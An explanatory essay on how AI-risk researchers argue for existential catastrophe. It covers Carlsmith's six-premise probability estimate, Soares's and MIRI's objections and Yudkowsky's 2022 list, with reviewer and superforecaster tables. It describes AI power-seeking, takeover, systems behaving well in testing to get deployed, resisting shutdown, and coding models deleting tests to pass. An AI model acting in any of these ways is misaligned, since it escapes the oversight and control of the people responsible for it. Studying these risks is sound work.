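# Why leading AI pessimists rejected step-by-step probability arguments, and the 2022 "List of Lethalities" they offered instead

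## The dispute and the people in it

Researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently take control of the future away from humans have long disagreed about how to argue for this. One way is to split the argument into premises, give each a probability and multiply them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith, multiplies six premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but put the chance at 77%, which he thought was a bit low. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, for which Carlsmith's own estimate was also about 5%.

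Most of that gap comes from different views about AI, but Soares also blamed the method. He wrote that breaking a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities has "a tendency to give answers that are much too low". His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger had the same complaint, and the three mostly explained their own pessimism in other forms, such as long dialogues with people who disagreed with them. Then, in June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a numbered list, without probabilities, of difficulties, each of which he thinks is on course to defeat attempts to survive advanced AI.

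### The shared worry

Carlsmith calls the bad outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and he thinks a permanent loss of human control to machines probably would too.

Carlsmith starts from the idea that humans dominate the planet because of how they think, so building agents that think much better is "playing with fire". People often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this comparison only suggestive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never decided the fate of mice, and they had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. His argument needs two further ideas to get from "powerful" to "dangerous".

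An AI system is misaligned when problems with its objectives lead it to behave in ways its makers did not intend. A mild example is a coding model that deletes tests to get a passing result. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* remembers earlier models doing this more often than current ones. Carlsmith's report concerns a narrower and more serious kind of misalignment, in which the system tries to gain or keep power that nobody meant it to have.

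The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any project, so a capable planner has some reason to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Carlsmith therefore thinks a misaligned, power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a leaking reactor, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

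### Who they are

Carlsmith is a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he announced that he was moving to the AI company Anthropic, where he now works on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's short biography *Joe Carlsmith*.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that was studying the dangers of smarter-than-human AI long before many people were interested in the subject. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is its best-known writer. Soares was its executive director when he commented on Carlsmith, and he later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Bensinger has done much of the work of making MIRI's arguments readable. For example, he summarised Soares's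 replies to Carlsmith, and in 2023 he twice restated the pessimists' case.

Paul Christiano stands somewhat apart from both camps. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). His reply to Yudkowsky's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, criticizes it but starts from the view that powerful AI has "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". None of these five people thinks the risk is small enough to ignore. Even Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate is much lower than Soares's, called the risk "disturbingly substantive".

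### The probability involved

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true given that another is. For example, perhaps one in ten people on a street carry an umbrella on average, but seven in ten do when it is raining.

To find the chance that several things all happen, one multiplies along the chain, and each later number has to be conditional on everything before it. Take a two-day outdoor market that makes money only if both days stay dry, in a season when half of all days are wet. A half times a half gives 25%. But dry weather tends to last. If a dry Saturday makes a dry Sunday 80% likely, the right answer is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. For three events the rule is:

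P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith formally follows this rule by marking, for each premise after the first, which earlier premises it assumes. Soares doesn't dispute the rule, but he doubts whether people estimate the later probabilities properly, and he calls the steps in Carlsmith's argument "allegedly conditional".

An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur, like the market's good weekend, so each extra requirement makes it less likely. An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things is enough, so each extra route makes it more likely. For example, a car may fail to start because of a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter motor. If each fault has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

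When an outcome is conjunctive, its opposite is disjunctive. The market's weekend succeeds only if both days are dry, so it fails if either day is wet. In the same way, if catastrophe requires six things to happen, humanity escapes it if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks this is backwards, and that survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right together. Much of the dispute depends on who is correct about that.

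Carlsmith combined two methods. The first, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, sets out a case as numbered premises and a conclusion, so that a reader can assess each premise alone. The second, a staged estimate, gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones and multiplies the results. Someone could use the first method and still reject the second.

### From 2015 to 2026

The argument about staged estimates goes back to the 2016 Republican presidential primary. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to get through, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame" in the summary in *Multiple stage fallacy*, and gave him at best an even chance at each, which multiplies out to at most 1 in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his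 chance of winning the nomination at around 75%, whereas even odds on the last two stages would have implied 25%.

Yudkowsky wrote this up on Facebook as a clear case of a mistake he had been warning people about. He named it the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each a middling probability. One election is weak evidence, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky granted that a low starting estimate for Trump might not have been crazy. Jeff Kaufman objected to the name straight away. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's staged estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) a far worse example than Silver's. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and that he would like to see more examples of people using the approach before anyone called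 it a fallacy.

Carlsmith knew about the objection by the time he made his report public in April 2021. He had added an appendix meant to guard against some of the problems with multi-step arguments. Soares guessed that criticisms of a draft by people at MIRI may have prompted it. Carlsmith called his probability estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note saying that it had risen above 10%.

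Soares's comments came out in late 2021 with Carlsmith's answers between the paragraphs, so the page reads more like a conversation than a review. Around the same time, MIRI was publishing its dialogues, which were lightly edited discussions between its staff and outside researchers. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) credits the dialogues to Richard Ngo, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah, alongside the three from MIRI.

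Yudkowsky's list followed on 5 June 2022. Christiano replied on 19 June with his own numbered list, which began with his agreements and then gave a longer set of disagreements that he described as "mostly stated without argument". The most prominent statement of the pessimists' case and the most prominent reply to it were therefore both lists, a form quite unlike Carlsmith's step-by-step probability argument.

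Bensinger then tried twice in 2023 to produce something easier to use. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he offered ten points because he thought the 2022 list was rather long and put specific technical problems ahead of the basics. His other attempt, dated 7 May, answered the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked whether the argument had a canonical source, preferably one with premises and a conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) gave Chalmers roughly what he had asked for, but expressed his reservation about it by calling the argument "artificially structured" in the title.

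People are still writing new versions of the case. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) is one recent attempt, and in February 2026 Soares was in Austin taking questions about the book. The 2022 list has nevertheless kept its standing. Four years later, *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* counted 43 points in it and still described it as Yudkowsky's most authoritative explanation of his views, but said that events had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Several commenters disagreed.

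### Three questions that get mixed up

When someone objects to a staged estimate, or to a list of difficulties, it is often unclear which of three complaints they are making.

They may mean that a step-by-step argument does not give people's reasons for holding the view. This was Bensinger's reservation about what Chalmers wanted. People who expect disaster got there, he wrote, by "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and different lines carried the most weight for different people. If he is right, a chain of premises could be a decent argument for the conclusion even if nobody reached it that way. Soares's comments show a milder version of the same problem. His idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about did not quite match Carlsmith's definition, and he decided to keep using his own.

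Or they may mean that the form gives inaccurate numbers, which is the complaint the Trump forecast bears on. This is separate from whether the stages reflect how the forecaster actually thinks. Silver may have thought about the race in exactly his six stages, and his number still looked bad by the following spring.

The worry may instead be about whether an outsider can check the case. Someone who has not spent years on the subject needs to be able to find the step they doubt and see how the conclusion changes without it. Carlsmith cared about this more than about his 5% estimate. He wrote that his main hope was to lay out the arguments in a way that "can facilitate productive debate", and there is some evidence that he succeeded. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has an appendix that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises one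 by one, though the two sets are not identical. Even Soares, who doubted the method, used Carlsmith's premises to work out where the two of them disagreed.

Soares thought Carlsmith's probability estimate was far too low and did not fully share his definitions, but he closed by calling the work "a good breed of analysis". He could consistently reject the estimate and still approve of this kind of analysis.

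This also limits what each side can establish. If multiplying along a chain biases estimates downward, Carlsmith's 5% deserves less trust, but his premises may be just as useful to argue over. Soares's 77% gets no direct support, because he also multiplied to reach it. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky can sincerely explain why they expect the worst, but a reader new to the field may still have no good way to tell whether they are right.

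## The case for premise-by-premise probability reports

Carlsmith wanted outsiders to be able to dispute his argument one premise at a time. His report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but he said in the post introducing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that the views were rough and his own.

Carlsmith also tried to rely on fewer assumptions than some earlier writers had. He put less emphasis on the possibility of AI improving extremely quickly or a single actor coming to dominate the world, and he avoided treating AI systems as maximisers of a mathematical utility function. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether he was right.

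### The systems in question

Carlsmith's argument is about "APS" systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

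AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model doesn't qualify just because it writes a good business plan on request, since writing a plan isn't the same as choosing actions to achieve something. But a collection of simpler programs might qualify. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with one program to suggest plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, another to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another to split the plans into tasks. None of these programs needs the goal of running a company, but together they plan with strategic awareness.

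Carlsmith also defines two kinds of alignment that concern power-seeking, or "PS". Both rule out cases where problems with a system's objectives lead it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. A system is fully PS-aligned if this wouldn't happen on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it doesn't happen on any input the system will in fact receive. For example, an AI that would resist shutdown during a war, but never operates during one, could be practically PS-aligned without being fully PS-aligned. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. Practical PS-alignment may be easier, since developers can also achieve it by limiting what a system can do or the situations it faces.

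### The six premises

Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
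| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the first premise, Carlsmith drew on Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invited readers with different views about AI progress to use their own probability. The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because companies may be able to get the valuable work they want from specialised programs that don't plan. Carlsmith thought people had a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine would need for a given task. He still gave the premise 80%, mainly because planning seems so useful for tasks like running a business or designing experiments.

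The wording of premise 3 is complicated because it compares two kinds of system that developers might build. Carlsmith was worried about systems that look good enough to use but aren't safe. If unsafe systems were obviously unsafe and nobody wanted them, it wouldn't matter much even if safe ones were very hard to build. With methods like today's, developers pick systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives inside. A system might even behave well in testing so that people will deploy it. But he also thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems and that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, so he gave the premise a probability of 40%.

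A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Before failures on that scale, Carlsmith expected quite a few warning shots, smaller failures that alarm people while they can still respond. He also noted that companies have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. He still gave premise 4 a probability of 65%, because he expected some developers to be careless and the careful ones to feel pressure to keep up. He gave premise 5 only 40%, because he thought people might correct the problem even after a trillion dollars of damage.

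One could dispute premise 6 by holding that any AI intelligent enough to take over would also have good values. Carlsmith doubts this. He argues that an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

### Why put a number on every step

Carlsmith thought numbers would communicate his views better than phrases like "significant risk". They also let readers work out what their own views imply. Someone who accepts his other figures gets about 8% if they regard premise 1 as settled, and about 0.8% if they give it a 10% chance. In *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, a reader's own figures for all six premises, including 55% for premise 3 and 85% for premise 4, multiply out to about 14%.

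Splitting the argument up can also reveal steps that a shorter version hides. "Misaligned AI will take over" assumes that someone builds such a system, that someone uses it and that nobody manages to stop it. A person who forecasts the conclusion directly may not notice that it depends on all three. In defending his method, Carlsmith accepted that multiplying many estimates could introduce biases, but said that this didn't show any other method to be better, and that some events really do depend on many conditions.

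### His warnings about the method

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk* lists unusually many reasons to distrust its own final probability. People may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case every extra premise lowers the final probability. To show how strong this effect can be, the report describes a simulation that drew all six probabilities at random from between 10% and 90%, and the average product was only 1–2%.

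Carlsmith also accepted that catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk as he saw it, and he said he would probably add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

Small changes of opinion also change the total a lot. His low estimates for each premise gave about 1%, and his high estimates gave about 40%. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* show that an earlier draft gave 0.1% for the low end. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

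Carlsmith had two further doubts about the argument as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong. He also noticed that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. These doubts suggest that 5% might be too high, whereas the problems with multiplying mostly suggest that it is too low. He tried to allow for both but admitted that this was difficult.

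### Shorter and positive versions

In the appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument to see whether the number or wording of the premises had affected his answer. In the short version, the three-premise one that Soares used, he gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building something misaligned but attractive, and 20% to the misaligned systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He lowered the second figure from 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and he thought a misaligned system would be less likely to look worth deploying without them.

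He also turned the short version around so that it describes how things could go well. There is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that alignment isn't so much harder, and if it is, there is still an 80% chance that the misaligned systems don't cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is therefore

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 95%

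Another version does the same with all six premises and also gives about 95%.

This agreement is weak evidence that the original 5% was sound. Carlsmith had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he said he was too used to the six premises for the exercise to remove much bias. A better test would have been to give each version to people who hadn't seen the others. He thought expanding the argument into many more premises might also be valuable, but he didn't try it.

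### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report by questionnaire. The questionnaire first asked whether the project made sense, how they would summarise the argument, and whether they found it clear and convincing. Reviewers then went through the report section by section, giving objections and a rough probability for each premise conditional on the earlier ones. Finally, they said whether any of Carlsmith's figures seemed unreasonable and gave their own overall probability. The questionnaire explained that calling something less than 10% likely meant they would rather bet $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on it.

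Carlsmith published the reviews, with his replies to some of them, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and later added two more. The twelve reviewers included four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), two people known for forecasting AI (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland), Soares, Neel Nanda, Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. The numbered columns refer to the six premises.

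| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4–6 together | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
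| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers gave their own totals, which don't always equal the product of their premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, for instance, but he gave 65% overall. The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. The median is a little under 3%, but Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the totals aren't a survey of expert opinion.

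People could reach the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but that misaligned ones, if deployed, would almost certainly do great damage. The engineer thought APS systems were very likely and hard to align, but was optimistic that warning shots would lead people to fix problems before they became very harmful. If each had published only a total, they would have appeared to agree. Ben West, commenting on the published reviews, liked the format because it made clear which considerations each reviewer's conclusion depended on.

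Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also had similar totals for different reasons. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) praised the report for setting out the case so systematically. He gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, and most of his objections were about what would happen afterwards. He argued that any misaligned AI would arrive in a world full of other powerful AIs, companies and armies, and that competition would keep it in check as it restrains powerful companies and states now.

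Carlsmith replied that humans also limit one another's power, and this hasn't protected chimpanzees. He argued that competition among AIs would protect people only if people had aligned AIs that could keep up, or some other lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner was counting partly on advantages like better cybersecurity and control over computer chips. Carlsmith thought these would give people more time at best, and he suspected that this was their main disagreement. They didn't resolve it, but whether such advantages would last is a much more specific question than whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%.

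Garfinkel considered premise 3 the most important point of disagreement. He imagined training an AI never to harm people and never to use fire exits. In a new building it might fail to recognise a fire exit and walk through it, while still refusing to hurt anyone. Such a system would be misaligned but wouldn't be seeking power, and he couldn't see why such an outcome was unlikely. He drew an analogy with trousers, which would explode if someone put gunpowder in the pockets, although no sensible way of making them would lead to that. He thought it still an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash.

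The questionnaire also turned up problems with the premises. Garfinkel found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic, and he would rather have estimated disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed there was some ambiguity. He added that AIs might outgrow human institutions through their own successful economy without causing any "damage", in which case premise 4 could be false and humans could still lose control. Garfinkel was also unsure what would count as disempowerment in less dramatic scenarios, which is awkward because disempowerment is the main thing Carlsmith was trying to forecast.

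### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put a very similar set of questions to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of predicting events. Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The medians were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, all higher than his own figures, but only 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three. The median for the whole argument was 1%.

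The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith up to premise 3. Their medians imply about a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, compared with 21% on his figures. But given those three premises, their medians imply only about a 0.5% chance that the other three are true, compared with his 25%. Arguing about when APS systems will arrive or how hard alignment is would therefore not address why their overall estimate is lower than his.

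Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' view. Most of the written arguments he had read so far hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He was also less inclined to defer to them on premise 6, which he thought was largely a philosophical question. But premise 6 accounts for little of the gap, since the superforecasters' medians already imply only about a 0.5% chance that humanity is disempowered at all.

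### What Carlsmith later changed

When Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022, he didn't say what had changed his mind or which premises he had revised. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would be enough, as would smaller increases to several premises. This omission matters because the report was meant to let people trace a difference in totals back to its source.

Carlsmith came to think that he had written too little about the structure of an AI's motivations and the trade-offs it would face before seeking power, a weakness he had partly conceded in his replies to Garfinkel. In the report, he had argued that a misaligned APS system would, by default, also seek power. The fire-exit example made him less sure of this, since an AI can give too little weight to a rule without having a goal that power would help it reach. He agreed that it might be better to ask directly how hard it is to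 prevent power-seeking, and said that the usual approach of starting from misalignment in general might be "unnecessarily circuitous".

Carlsmith's original report already touched on trade-offs, noting that most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He meant this as a defence of instrumental convergence, since people who don't seem power-hungry will still take power when it is easy to get. But it also means that knowing power would be useful to an AI isn't enough to predict that the AI will seek it. The prediction also depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed, what the AI could gain by cooperating, and whether it has other motives that count against a takeover. None of the six premises covers these factors separately, so a reader has to allow for them when choosing numbers for premises 3 and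 4.

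## Why the pessimists said the report did not state their view

Soares thought Carlsmith had divided the argument in the wrong way, but he could still use the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put his own figures into the three-premise version and got 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%. For the six-premise version, he guessed 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which comes to about 69%. The last column below shows the overall probability when just one of Carlsmith's figures is replaced with Soares's.

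| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| The misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |

The first premise makes the least difference, although it accounts for most of the 23% chance Soares gave of avoiding this catastrophe. Fifteen percentage points of that chance are for worlds where the dangerous systems don't arrive by 2070.

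Besides worrying about multiplying probabilities, Soares thought the premises didn't match how he understood the danger. Someone can make the first complaint without the second. Garfinkel, for example, said in a comment on the reviews Carlsmith published that having so many premises may have made his own estimate of 0.4% too low, even if catastrophe does require all of them.

### A different idea of which systems are dangerous

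Soares didn't use the APS definition when he thought about the risk. He worried about AI that could carry out chains of reasoning long and deep enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff". Carlsmith asked what this included, and according to Bensinger's summary of the answer, it meant things like nanotechnology, biotechnology, unlimited hacking ability, direct manipulation of human minds and physical effects nobody has discovered yet.

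Soares also counted more things as planning than he thought Carlsmith did. Suppose engineers train a model to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme and score it on its average error. The model will focus mostly on atoms deep inside the enzyme, although only a few atoms at the binding site determine whether the enzyme does the job the engineers want. Soares concluded that any AI able to design a working molecular machine must focus on what the machine will do, and he was willing to call that planning in pursuit of an objective.

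Carlsmith was sympathetic but wasn't sure that this sort of planning would lead an AI to seek power. He doubted that squirrels, which evolved to hide nuts for the winter, work out other ways to survive it. He suggested that an AI might be able to design advanced technology in a similarly rigid way. Soares agreed that, if so, finding such a method should be everyone's top priority, but he didn't expect one to exist.

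This difference in definitions probably affected the numbers. Soares gave premise 2 a probability of 100%, while Carlsmith doubted it mainly because tools that don't plan might be good enough. That doubt mostly disappears if every sufficiently capable tool counts as a planner.

Soares called his concept broader than Carlsmith's, but it is narrower in one respect. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for advanced capability low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. An AI that outperformed every human at business strategy but couldn't design a pathogen could be an APS system without being "scary" in Soares's sense. Some of the gap between 20% and 95% on the last premise may therefore exist because the two were picturing different systems. Soares suspected this, and thought some of the disagreement might belong under the premise about alignment.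 On the first premise, the mismatch makes their disagreement larger than it looks, because Soares gave a higher probability to a more demanding kind of system. Carlsmith noticed this and said he was open to a bet.

Soares said his own concept covered something "more like an alien mind than like an extension of a human's will". Carlsmith didn't want to build that into his definition, because he wanted to leave open whether the systems would be aligned. Soares also thought strategic awareness didn't matter much, since an AI that people used to end the danger might not need it. Carlsmith replied that it does matter for an AI that takes over, because his argument for expecting such an AI to seek power depends on the AI understanding what it could gain from power.

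None of this made the premises unusable. Soares expected the substitution to "mostly go fine", and for most of the conversation it did.

### Beliefs that affect every premise

Before making any criticisms, Soares listed some background beliefs and warned that he was "not trying to make a large conjunctive argument". He cared much more about whether an AI could wipe out humanity in an afternoon than about whether it could make money on the stock market. He thought an AI would mainly need to think very well to do this, because it could get money anonymously and hire people over the internet for the physical work. He also expected abilities to rise suddenly as thinking improved. To illustrate this, he said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

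Each of these beliefs affects several steps in Carlsmith's argument, but none is itself a step. If abilities rise suddenly, for instance, researchers have less time to fix alignment, and the first serious failure is more likely to be one they can't recover from. Soares gives 95% to each of two premises largely because of the same belief, though a reader may assume that he formed two separate opinions. Carlsmith's format has no place for that belief, and I think this is the best reason for saying that the premises failed to represent Soares's view.

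Carlsmith questioned Soares's beliefs. He pointed out that aeroplanes at first flew only a few hundred feet and took years to get much further, and that word processors also improved gradually. He found the example of the six-year-olds more persuasive. He then asked how Soares's optimism would change if AI improved more slowly, or if it were harder for one system to overpower everyone else. An answer would have given readers a version of the argument based on Soares's own beliefs, but Soares thought it was almost settled that such an overwhelming advantage was possible, and he gave no figures.

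Carlsmith accepted that there were other sensible ways to divide up the argument besides his six premises. He thought it would be worth trying versions built around factors such as the speed of AI progress and how competently society responds, in which the risk would remain substantial even if some of the pessimistic assumptions were false. He said he hoped to do more of this.

### Catastrophes outside the premises

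Soares said his 77% was probably too low, partly because it left out catastrophes that "don't quite satisfy all three" premises. His main example was someone accidentally deploying a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He also had in mind strange events in general that would not fit some clause in Carlsmith's wording.

The wording of the alignment premise did fit his expectations badly. He predicted that people would feel forced to use AI that looked unsafe, perhaps because a foreign government had already copied it and was running it more recklessly. Carlsmith found this easy to imagine, but he had already allowed for people knowingly deploying misaligned systems under competitive pressure when he assigned that premise a probability. His argument therefore covered most such cases.

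The premise also compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, whereas Soares was thinking about a deadline. He expected alignment to be too hard to finish between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one, though not harder than anything humanity had ever done. For him, hoping to finish in time was like hoping that new code won't have bugs. Carlsmith expected researchers to get years of useful practice on relevantly similar systems first, so he didn't see the problem as a last-minute rush.

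He also doubted that many catastrophes would fall outside the premises. Nearly any scenario in which AI permanently takes over involves a trillion dollars of damage at some point, and most involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. The exceptions he could think of didn't seem to him to make up close to half the risk.

Even if they did, his estimate would only rise from 5% to 10%. Lifland, who was more pessimistic, gave 30% to catastrophe through the six premises and about 35–40% to any existential catastrophe involving AI. This complaint can justify raising the total by some percentage points, but it can't explain why one person gets 5% and another 77%.

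### What survival would require

Soares objected to the positive version of Carlsmith's argument. Its three routes to safety are just the original premises negated, so he didn't find the resulting 95% chance of safety reassuring. He wanted to see an argument in which survival requires several things to go right together.

He gave an example. Suppose that humanity will survive to 2070 only if:

- there are at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
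- the technical problem of alignment is pretty easy (75%);
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60, or a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said that these weren't his own probabilities. He argued that both these and Carlsmith's look like the answers of a cautious person who avoids extremes. But the first set gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and Carlsmith's gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. The two chances should add up to 100%, so anyone who finds both sets reasonable still has 72.5 percentage points to account for. Soares thought Carlsmith should have tried to resolve this conflict.

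Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether humanity would need all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and *q* is the chance of surviving when at least one of them fails, then:

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × *q*

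With *q* at 30%, survival rises to about 46%, so Carlsmith's doubt makes a large difference. But *q* would have to be about 94% to bring survival back to 95%. Someone who accepts Soares's three probabilities can agree with Carlsmith's total only if they think the conditions hardly matter.

Carlsmith also didn't know how to put a probability on "humanity needs all three". He was already giving some chance to survival without them, so he wasn't sure what the further number would measure. He suggested a different argument with only two premises: that AGI will arrive by 2070, and that people at MIRI are right about the chance of disaster if it does. This would state the pessimists' conclusion accurately, but readers would have to decide how much to trust them without seeing any of their reasons.

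Carlsmith's example of a claim that requires many separate things to happen was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on the next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It would be silly to complain that splitting this prediction into steps made it look unlikely. Soares agreed that some claims require many things to happen and others do not, and said that survival, rather than catastrophe, was the outcome that did.

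The report and the pessimists could both be partly right. Suppose catastrophe requires both that dangerous AI exists and that people lose control of it. If there are ten different ways to lose control, people must avoid all ten once the AI exists. Bensinger later described one part of the case similarly in his ten-point essay for MIRI. He called the claim that AI will quickly outperform people at science and engineering "disjunctive", because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

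On this reading, Carlsmith's premises cover Soares's conditions for survival, and someone who accepts those conditions should give the premises high probabilities, as Soares did. His objection suggests that a reader who looks only at the premises may miss some of the ways each could come true, but it doesn't show that the premises are wrong.

### Avoiding disaster and reaching safety

Lifland made a similar complaint in his review, which Carlsmith added to the published set in October 2022. Lifland knew about Soares's objection but explained his own by comparing AI to a strategy board game. Good players think about which positions would put them in control, rather than just trying not to lose on the next turn. In the same way, Lifland wanted people to ask how the world could reach a state where an AI catastrophe was extremely unlikely and would stay that way.

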